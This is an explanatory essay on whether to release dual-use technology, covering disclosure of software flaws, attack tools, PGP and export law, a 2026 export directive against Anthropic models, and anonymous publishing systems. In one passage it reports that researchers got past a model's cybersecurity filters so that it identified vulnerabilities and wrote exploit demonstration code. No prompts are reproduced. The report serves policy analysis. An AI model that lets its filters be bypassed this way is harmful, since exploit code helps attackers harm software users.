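# Deciding whether to release dual-use technology, from anonymous publishing systems to AI models

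## What a release decision is and how its benefits and harms are weighed

A release decision is the choice of what to make available, to whom, when and with what safeguards. It is hardest for dual-use technology, which can be used for good or harm with little or no change. Suppose a developer has finished a program that lets people publish and read material without revealing who or where they are. A reporter in a police state could use it to describe conditions in a prison, and an extortionist could use it to post stolen medical records. Because both would run the same code, a back door that exposed the extortionist would also expose the reporter. The developer could release the program to everyone now, give it only to a few groups that work with reporters, or delete it.

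Programmers, employers, journal editors and government officials have all faced some version of this choice over encryption software, censorship-resistant systems (which leave no single party able to remove or alter what people publish on them), research on dangerous viruses and, since 2019, AI models. Open publication means making a paper, code or model available to anyone, with no control over later use. Much of the difficulty comes from the fact that this is an irreversible release, because the maker cannot recall copies once others have them. A developer who waits can still publish later, which is a reason to hesitate, but not a decisive one, because the reporter goes without protection in the meantime.

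### The range of choices

Between posting everything and deleting everything lie several partial choices, which differ in what outsiders get and in how much control the maker keeps.

| Choice | What outsiders get | Can the maker take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | Nothing, unless they rediscover or steal the work | There is nothing to take back |
| A paper without code | The idea, which skilled readers can rebuild | No |
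| Restricted access | Use of the technology, for approved users only or through a service its maker controls | Mostly, if it stays on the maker's machines; not if users hold copies |
| Code | A program they can run, study and change | No |
| Model weights | A trained AI model they can run and change | No |
| An easy-to-use tool | The same abilities without the expertise | No |
| Staged release | One step at a time, with pauses to watch for misuse | Only the steps not yet taken |

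A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the program huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Without the weights, the program produces gibberish. Anyone who has the program, the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers and processes users' requests there. It can therefore refuse a request, log it, close the user's account, or add a filter within a day of noticing a misuse. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot see the requests or block them. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

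### Five things to ask

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer the most orderly method for comparing these choices. The two Oxford researchers wrote the paper while AI researchers were arguing over OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger versions of its text generator, GPT-2. They ask only whether disclosing a given piece of knowledge would do more to promote its misuse or to prevent it, and the answer depends on five factors.

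The first factor is counterfactual possession, meaning whether an attacker or defender would have got the knowledge without the publication. Attackers may discover it themselves or hear of it from other attackers. Defenders may already know it too. They learn nothing from a paper warning of a technology's one obvious misuse, but a report of a single weakness is very useful to them when a system has thousands of hidden ones.

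The effect of a publication also depends on whether its readers can understand and apply it. Some attackers do not read research or cannot follow it. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without a laboratory and years of practice. Knowledge that helps one side can also help the other. For example, a description of how a detector works also helps attackers evade it.

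The three remaining factors concern only defenders. The first is how many more people will look for a solution once they have heard of the problem. The second is whether an effective solution exists or the weakness is part of the system's basic design. The third is how hard the solution is to spread. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing one file, whereas people have to change their habits one by one.

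To benefit from publication, an attacker must get the knowledge and be able to use it. A defender must do the same, but also needs people to work on a fix, a fix that they can find, and a way to get it to everyone at risk. If the defender lacks any of these, publication helps only the attacker.

The method also shows which attackers gain most. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. An attacker's gain is roughly the chance that they could use the published knowledge multiplied by the chance that they would otherwise have lacked it. With invented numbers, an intelligence service could almost certainly use a new technique (0.95) but would probably have found it anyway (a 0.1 chance of lacking it), so the product is about 0.1. A teenager who can barely use the technique (0.05) and would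 never have found it (1.0) gets 0.05. A criminal gang with two competent programmers might have chances of 0.6 and 0.9, for a product of 0.54.

This zone depends on what the developer releases. Ready-made attack code extends it down to the teenager, while a discovery that only a handful of scientists could have made extends it up to the intelligence service. For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a scientific insight helps capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves, code helps less capable groups, and model weights help those who cannot afford the training. Withholding the code from a paper can therefore make a real difference, although, as they concede, others often build on such a paper and lower the barrier later.

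This analysis covers only the security effects of deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out accidents and the benefits of openness for economic growth, science, international cooperation and public oversight of research. They say that a publication with a negative security value may still be worth making. The omission matters a great deal for the anonymity program described at the start. The program's whole purpose is to keep the reporter safe, but that benefit barely counts in this analysis because protecting the reporter does nothing to defend anyone against the extortionist.

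### A flaw in software

Computer security researchers have the longest experience with such decisions. A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used program can publish it, tell only the company that makes the program, or keep quiet. Researchers usually warn the company first, wait for a patch that corrects the code, and then publish the details.

According to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, its researchers had let vendors set the date of publication for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team then gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and Project Zero had disclosed 95 without a patch.

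Shevlane and Dafoe's five factors favor publishing software flaws. Attackers often find the same flaws on their own, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. A typical Project Zero report describes one flaw in a chain, and the team argues that anyone able to build the rest of the chain could have managed without the report. Publication, or the threat of it, gets the vendor's engineers working on a fix. A patch is usually possible, often takes only weeks to write, and removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users with little effort.

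AI has started to change this arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* (2026) reported that Project Zero announced on 13 November 2026 that it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, and would shorten the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It also dropped the extra month it had allowed for a patch to reach users. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero argues that language models make attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the wait, and that attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately.

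The same tools change two of the five factors, with opposite effects on the case for publishing. They help attackers use a published report, which makes publication more dangerous, but they also make it more likely that attackers already have the flaw, which makes secrecy less useful. Project Zero thinks the second effect matters more. The vendors it consulted feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, which is partly why the 30-day rule doesn't take effect until 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets similar limits for reports from January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, but keeps the month's wait between a patch and the full technical details. So two well-informed organisations disagree about whether that wait still protects anyone.

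They also disagree about whether to tell some people about a flaw before the public. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI proposed after flaws were found in PHP, a language that runs many websites. First, the maintainers and their technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. Selected organisations that protect others then learn of it early, followed by governments, and then by more distributors and operators. Public guidance follows the patch. The plan applies restricted access and staged release to a single piece of knowledge. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who is included.

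The assumption that patches come easily is also in doubt. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. Still, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up" under shorter deadlines. A deadline works by putting pressure on someone who could act faster, and an unpaid maintainer with forty reports waiting may not be able to.

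### A lock with a master key

Even Project Zero makes exceptions to its rule for some hardware. Its longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processor chips. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a more extreme case. In many offices, hotels and apartment buildings, each lock opens with either its own key or a master key that opens them all. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a method for working out the master key from one ordinary key.

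Everyone who holds an ordinary key to a building with a master-key system is now a possible attacker. Blaze wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys, which buildings use because they are convenient. Locks can't be updated over the internet, so someone has to visit each door with tools and new parts. Most locks could therefore remain unchanged even if publication alerted every building owner.

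Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility for publishing a weakness in master-keyed locks. Shevlane and Dafoe read the quarrel as a clash between two professional cultures, each with habits suited to the technology it worked with. "Let the users decide for themselves" is good advice in software, where users can install a patch, but it mostly leaves the manager of a building with four hundred master-keyed doors to pay for the fix. Still, an owner who knows of the weakness can keep the most valuable rooms off the master key, and if burglars already knew the trick, publication informed only the owners. The case against publishing rests on the cost of the fix, and it would be much weaker if counterfactual possession, the likelihood that burglars would have the knowledge without publication, turned out to be high.

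Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much of the misuse of AI is closer to the case of locks than to that of software. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. The fraud exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would bring expense, surveillance and false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publication would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases. However, this depends on which weakness a model is used to exploit. Engineers can patch the flaws that a model finds in software, so such a model is closer to the software case for as long as they can keep up.

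### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers who want to publish often argue that another group will soon release the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want to exclude this argument, even though it looks like an instance of counterfactual possession. They think a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten laboratories are close to the same dangerous result, and all ten would prefer that nobody published it. Each expects one of the others to publish, concludes that its own restraint would achieve nothing, and publishes. Their predictions about each other were correct, but together they produced the outcome that none of them wanted. The excuse that someone else will publish anyway is also easy to believe for anyone who would like the credit.

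But no researcher decides for the whole field. If nine laboratories hold back and the tenth publishes a month later, attackers still get the knowledge. Defenders may be worse off, because the published version comes from the least careful group, which may not have warned vendors or released defensive tools. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Shevlane and Dafoe's method, which lets a researcher count the chance that an attacker will discover the knowledge alone. The rule excludes the chance that another researcher will publish it, though the harm to the victim is the same in both cases.

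The best reply to the excuse that someone else will publish anyway is that colleagues, unlike attackers, respond to norms, and that no norm could start if everyone waited for it to be universal. This is persuasive in a small field whose members watch one another, but much less so where one outsider can defeat everyone else's restraint. Even there, the excuse justifies less than people want it to, since a rival who will publish in two months leaves two months to prepare defences. Software researchers already reason this way. They cite the likelihood that someone else will find a flaw to argue for a shorter deadline, but they still warn the vendor first. AI developers later came to rely on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow, which is close to the consideration Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to leave out.

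### The dispute over published attack tools

Security professionals agree fairly well about reporting flaws, but they have never agreed about publishing the programs that exploit them. Companies hire "red teams" to attack their networks and show the defenders what they are missing. Members of these teams often put their tools online for anyone to use.

Andrew Thompson of the security company Mandiant argued in 2019 that unrestricted release of offensive security tools has "no viable justification". Richard Bejtlich, another critic, asked why the maintainers of Empire, a popular attack toolkit, were improving it when they had said they expected state hackers and malware authors to go on using it. Miessler's *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control* gives the usual answer, that defenders take a danger seriously only once a red team has demonstrated it. The critics' deeper complaint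 is that public tools give attackers free abilities that investigators cannot trace to any one group. This argument appears in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, where scriptjunkie lists arguments from both camps.

*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply to Thompson, argues for openness. Free tools let organisations with small budgets test their own networks, so restrictions would hurt them most. Widely known tools are also easier to detect, so attackers who use them save money on development but run a greater risk of being detected. Secrecy is also unreliable. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole attack tools from the US National Security Agency, which presumably guards its secrets as carefully as any organisation, and published them online.

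Supporters and critics of releasing attack tools can both cite Mimikatz, which steals passwords from Windows computers. According to scriptjunkie's list, its publication eventually led to Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects against that whole kind of theft. Patrick Fussell, who runs IBM's simulated attacks, writes in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that state hackers took up Mimikatz almost as soon as it appeared. The protection came years after the harm began, so how one judges the release depends largely on how one weighs the harm done in those years.

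The maker of Cobalt Strike, an offensive security tool, vets buyers and limits sales, but criminals run cracked copies. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike made up about half of the offensive security tools the company detected on malicious servers in 2025. This proves that a tool can leak despite vetting once buyers hold copies. Opponents of restriction take it as proof that vetting fails, but nobody knows how many more attackers would have used Cobalt Strike had it been free.

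The people who build a tool do not always decide whether to release it. Two members of Salesforce's red team built Meatpistol, a tool that cut the time to produce new variants of malicious code from days to seconds, and planned to publish it after a talk at the DefCon hacker conference. According to a case study from Santa Clara University, an executive forbade the release shortly before the event and then told them to cancel the talk, but they gave it anyway.

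For those who do have the choice, Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, proposes questions similar to Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. Could an attacker of average skill work out the attack without the tool? Is there a patch, and have people had time to install it? If not, is there a workaround, and would publication make the vendor act faster? Could users find out whether they are at risk without the tool? Caudill had once published an article on the mistakes in a piece of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The article showed victims a possible way to recover their files but also showed the criminals what to fix. Years later, Caudill was still not sure that publishing it had been right.

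Fussell long thought that the benefits of sharing techniques among professionals usually outweighed the harms, but now doubts that this will last. Less experienced attackers used to need weeks of practice to use a published technique, which gave defenders time to respond. A language model trained on the same write-up shortens that delay. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups. Newcomers would then find it harder to learn, and security vendors that relied on public research would have to pay for partnerships.

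## PGP and the use of export law to stop a release

In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, gave away an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Developers who wait can usually publish later, but Zimmermann thought he might lose that choice because Congress seemed about to act against encryption software. He wanted to release PGP at once partly because nobody could recall it after people had copied it.

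Older ciphers use one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so two people must exchange that key safely before they can write to each other. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key, which unscrambles it and is never shared. PGP used RSA, which relies on multiplying two large primes being easy and recovering them from the product being very hard. For example, Alice picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the third power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper needs the two primes to work out her private exponent, 7. Finding them is easy for 33 but infeasible for a product several hundred digits long. Because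 RSA is slow, PGP encrypts the message with a single-key cipher and a new random key, and uses RSA only to send that key.

### A race against a bill

The threat came from Senate Bill 266, a large anticrime bill of 1991. As Zimmermann recounts in *Why I Wrote PGP*, one passage declared it "the sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when authorised by law. The passage was non-binding and did not mention a ban, but no maker of a program like PGP could comply with it, because only the recipient holds the private key. Zimmermann read the passage as a sign of what would follow. In the preface to a later book, he described 1991 as a race to release PGP before publishing such software became illegal.

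Zimmermann had meant to build a business around PGP. According to Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*, he put those plans aside, worked day and night for months and gave the program away, because "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground." In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalled sending it to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, a network for political activists that was accessible worldwide. Goen put it on bulletin boards around the country and on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, he marked the Usenet posting "US only".

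Congress dropped the passage soon afterwards, under protest from civil libertarians and industry. Zimmermann could have waited, although he had no way of knowing that in June. In his hurry, he released a first version that relied on a cipher of his own design, which turned out to be weak. Neither he nor the government could recall the program, and anyone who trusted that version had less protection than they thought. Volunteers helped to replace the cipher, and version 2.0 came out in September 1992 with what Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, called "much better cryptography".

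Jim Bidzos was the first to try to get PGP withdrawn. He ran the company that licensed the RSA patents and had refused Zimmermann a free licence. *Cypher Wars*, a 1994 article in *Wired*, describes how Bidzos pressed CompuServe, America Online and several universities to remove the program from their computers. Some of them could delete their own copies, but *Cypher Wars* reported that PGP was by then "impossible to contain".

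### The criminal investigation and the book

The US government then classed strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Officials generally approved only weak products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used some 250 computers to find one in three and a half hours. PGP 2.0 used 128-bit keys, which have far too many possible values for anyone to search this way.

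Americans could use PGP freely at home. The question was whether someone who put it on a network that foreigners could read had exported it. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann over this for three years. In January 1996, as Harrington (1996) reported in *Cyber Rebel*, his lawyer received a fax from the Justice Department: it had dropped the case. Prosecutors never charged Zimmermann, so no court ever ruled on whether uploading a program is an export, or on whether a "US only" label would have been a defence. Developers were left with three years of someone else's legal bills as their only guide. (Prosecutors have since tested a developer's responsibility for published code in another field, in the Tornado Cash cases.)

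While the investigation was still open, Zimmermann drew attention to an oddity in the export rules, which did not cover printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published *PGP Source Code and Internals*, which contained the whole program. Anyone could mail the book abroad, where a reader could scan the pages and, with some work, turn them back into software. European volunteers later did this with the printed code of version 5.0.

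The State Department drew the same line when the engineer Phil Karn asked about exporting Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. Officials told him that he could export the book freely, but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. The distinction made some sense, because retyping code takes effort and introduces errors, which stops some people. But having to retype the code would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service, presumably the government's main worry.

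### What the courts decided about code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper on it along with its human-readable source code. The State Department said he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Zimmermann supplied a declaration about why he had released PGP. Bernstein argued that the licence rule was a prior restraint, meaning that it let officials stop speech before anyone heard it. American courts treat prior restraint as the most suspect kind of censorship.

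Bernstein won three rulings in the district court. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in December that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then President Clinton had ordered commercial encryption moved off the munitions list and placed under the Commerce Department, and in 1997 Patel struck down Commerce's version of the scheme too.

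In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It objected to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence on almost any national security ground, they faced no firm deadline if an application went to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow and covered source code that cryptographers use to exchange ideas. It did not hold that all software is speech, or settle the status of object code, the machine-readable form that most users run. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a device for getting a computer to do something.

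That opinion is famous but not binding, because the full court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed its rules so that, from January 2000, companies could export most commercial encryption after a review, and anyone could post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government. Patel dismissed what was left of the case in 2003 because officials were no longer threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

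Other courts did not settle whether the export rules were lawful. A district judge in Washington rejected Karn's challenge in 1996, but an appeals court sent the case back after the rules moved to the Commerce Department. In *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should take account of what code can do, and returned the case without ruling on the regulations. There is therefore a good deal of legal authority for the claim that source code is speech, but much less for the conclusion often drawn from it, that a government cannot restrict publication of dangerous code. A licensing law with clear criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would have met most of the Ninth Circuit panel's objections.

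### Crime and privacy after PGP

Zimmermann (1996) told senators that cryptography can help criminals hide their activities, much as cars cause pollution and traffic jams. He thought the net effect would be good, but his evidence was that most people he talked to outside government agreed, and better evidence has accumulated since.

Federal and state investigators must report their wiretaps to the US courts, which publish yearly totals and have asked about encryption since 2001. The report for 2012 was the first to list wiretaps in which investigators could not get past the encryption, and it listed four. The harm that officials feared therefore barely appeared in these figures until two decades after PGP's release. In 2019 investigators encountered encryption in more than 400 of about 3,200 authorised wiretaps, and they could not read the messages in more than 90% of those cases. The timing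 suggests that the increase came from messaging apps that encrypt everything by default rather than from PGP.

These figures could both understate and overstate how much encryption hinders investigations. They leave out locked phones that police have seized and wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected only scrambled text. They also do not show how many of the 400 cases ended in a conviction anyway, through informants, location records or messages kept by someone else in the conversation. Attempts at a fuller count have been unreliable. The FBI said for months that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 devices in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted some several times; the *Washington Post* put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000.

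The promised benefit is just as hard to credit to one program. Strong encryption now protects browsers, banking apps and disks, as Zimmermann wrote in a 2021 essay quoted in Slashdot's *PGP Turns 30*. But researchers had published the mathematics in the 1970s, and online shops would have needed encryption with or without PGP. PGP gave people a tool if they could not write their own, but even they struggled to use it. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), volunteers had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0, and most failed. The program seems to have mattered most to a small number of people with strong reasons to learn it, such as journalists and activists, and as an argument against export limits, since by the late 1990s officials were defending limits on something that any foreigner could download.

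Police still have a serious argument for access to encrypted messages, because encryption can stop them from reading a kidnapper's messages even when a judge has found good grounds to intercept them. The FBI asks for what it calls responsibly managed encryption, which a provider could open under a court order. This is close to what Senate Bill 266 described, and in 1994 Congress placed a similar requirement on telephone carriers, which had to build in a way to carry out wiretaps.

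In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into several of those carriers and copied data, including information that police had sought under court orders. That December the US cybersecurity agency CISA told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the provider cannot read. CISA was recommending the type of software that the government's investigators had spent thirty years trying to limit. The breach does not prove that every system of lawful access must fail in the same way.

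### The directive of 12 June 2026

Export law again became a means of stopping a release when Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable, which is for the general public, has filters that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations that defend software and networks.

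Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreign employees of Anthropic working in the United States. The letter reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

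Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters, and the government had heard about it. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued from marginal risk that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, since other public models could do the same. The company later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. These were Anthropic's own tests of its own product, but they are specific, whereas the government never published its evidence.

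The two sides settled in under three weeks. On 26 June Commerce let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos again, around 100 organisations according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos remained available only to approved American organisations for the time being. Engadget reported that Lutnick said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and it promised government testers earlier access to future models.

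Anthropic also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Its four criteria are how much further the bypass takes a user than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much skill is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A shared scale might have spared everyone the three weeks, because in June the two parties had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was.

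The directive's legality is doubtful. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner in the world. The larger difficulty is whether remote use counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rules on releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country do not cover object code, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

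The essay's comparison addresses what is probably the government's best argument, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make chat replies one. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. As in Zimmermann's case, the dispute between the government and the developer ended without a ruling on what counts as an export.

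Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so under a statute and through a transparent process. The June directive had neither, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* observes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The Ninth Circuit panel had found much the same fault with encryption licensing 27 years earlier.

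### What export law can still reach

Commerce could stop Fable in an evening because Anthropic hosted the model and had never published its weights. PGP users, by contrast, had the whole program on their own machines, and Zimmermann kept no list of who they were. A letter ordering him to stop would not have affected their copies. Hosting makes a model easier to correct, but it also leaves users exposed to whoever can give its maker orders. At the G7 summit that June, President Macron warned that if America could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt its own AI companies as well as its allies. In the same weeks, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that could not be shut off this way.

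Export rules favour full publication because they generally do not apply to software and information that anyone can obtain without restriction. This exemption has roots in the same free-speech concerns as the Bernstein case. The Biden administration followed this approach when it wrote the first controls on model weights in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but open-weight models were exempt. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. Under such a rule, a developer needs permission to share weights with one foreign laboratory but not to post them for the whole world. That makes sense as a way to protect secrets, since published weights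 are no longer secret, but very little sense as a way to prevent misuse.

A government that wanted to control open weights would therefore have to act before publication, and would face the question that Bernstein's case left open. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are machine-produced numbers that no person can read as an argument. They still treat limits on open release as a form of prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This seems prudent, because the protections are useful to developers even if no court requires them.

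Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints."

The government has since tightened its control over computing power. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This limit could slow a company training its next large model, but it would do little to stop someone from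 running a model they have already downloaded, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The country where a developer works can also intervene before the upload. American proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models deal with copies already abroad, but China may control the models at the source. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October Beijing proposed adding AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, and ordered companies to register such exports in the meantime. Licensing Chinese technology abroad is one of the activities that require registration. A laboratory that posts its weights under an open licence is arguably licensing them to everyone abroad, though the draft leaves unclear what counts as exporting a model.

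## Publius, Gnutella and Freenet in 2000

PGP keeps a message private between two people, but it doesn't help someone keep a document public after a court, a government or a rich opponent has told the host to delete it. In 2000, three new systems made such deletion difficult. Publius came from AT&T's research laboratory, Gnutella from a small company that America Online (AOL) had bought, and Freenet from Ian Clarke, who had designed it as a student project in Edinburgh. AT&T let its researchers go ahead. AOL withdrew Gnutella within hours, but too late to stop it from spreading. Clarke wanted a network from which nobody, including him, could remove anything.

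### The closure of anon.penet.fi

Waldman, Rubin and Cranor (2000) introduced Publius in a paper that gives the Church of Scientology as its main example of a censor. Since 1994 the church had searched the internet for documents it regarded as secret. It pursued authors, internet providers and newspapers with copyright and trademark claims and, according to the paper, with intimidation and illegal searches. Some of the excerpts at issue were under fifty words long.

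Someone who feared a lawsuit could post through anon.penet.fi, a free remailer that Johan Helsingius, a Finnish computer consultant, ran in his spare time from 1993. The remailer, which had over half a million users, replaced each sender's name with a number and forwarded the message. Helsingius kept a list of the real email address behind each number so that users could receive replies, and this list gave anyone trying to identify a user a reason to pursue him.

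In January 1995 a user called "-AB-" posted a file about Scientology. According to *The Church of Scientology vs. anon.penet.fi* (Newman, 1996), a lawyer for the church told the Helsinki police that the user had stolen it from one of the church's computers in California. The police obtained a search warrant, and on 8 February Helsingius gave them the user's address, an alumni account at the California Institute of Technology. Private investigators working for the church went to the university the same day. The university refused to tell them whose account it was, but told the Los Angeles police.

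The next year the church wanted the names of two more users, who had posted parts of its confidential scriptures. A Helsinki court ordered Helsingius to hand over the names on 22 August 1996, and eight days later he shut the service down. In a press release, *Johan Helsingius closes his Internet remailer* (1996), he said that Finnish law left the privacy of internet messages unclear. *Johan Helsingius Gets Injunction in Scientology Case* (1996) announced that an appeals court had suspended the order that September. The court upheld the order the following June, according to the mailing-list report *Julf ordered to reveal anon IDs* (1997).

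A second accusation confused public accounts of the closure. Days before it, the London *Observer* called Helsingius "the Internet middleman who handles 90% of all child pornography", in a headline quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Figure Pulls Plug on His Anonymity Service*. Finnish police investigated the claim and found it groundless. Helsingius had blocked pictures from the remailer a year earlier, and the police knew of no case of anyone sending such images from Finland. He told the *New York Times* that he had closed the service over privacy, not pornography (Mendels, 1996, *Scientology Case and Finnish Law Blamed for Demise of Remail Service*). According to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, *Child Porn Allegations Prompt Closing of `Remailer'* (1996), those who regretted the closure included a British group that had used the remailer to help suicidal people who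 did not want to give their names.

Because Helsingius controlled the machine, he could block pictures for everyone with one change, but a court order could also expose any of his users. Later designers wanted to keep courts from exposing users, and they had trouble doing so without also losing the ability to stop abuse.

### The Eternity Service

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed the most thorough solution in 1996. *The Eternity Service* begins with the printing press. William Tyndale translated the New Testament into English in the 1520s. The authorities executed him for it, but by then printers had made some 50,000 copies and nobody could collect them all. But a web page exists on only a few servers, and a court can find and pressure their owners. Anderson therefore feared that electronic publishing would undo what printing had achieved, and he cited the church's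 raids on internet providers and on the Finnish remailer as evidence.

His service was meant to keep files available even if a court ordered their deletion. A customer might pay $99.95 in anonymous digital money to store a one-megabyte file for fifty years. In the simplest version, the customer's software would send copies to 100 servers around the world, keep a record of ten chosen at random so that it could check they still had the file, and destroy its record of the other 90. A court could make the customer reveal the ten names and make those servers delete the file, but 90 copies would remain on servers that nobody could list. Once out of the court's reach, the customer would broadcast a request for the file, and the servers would send it back through a chain of remailers.

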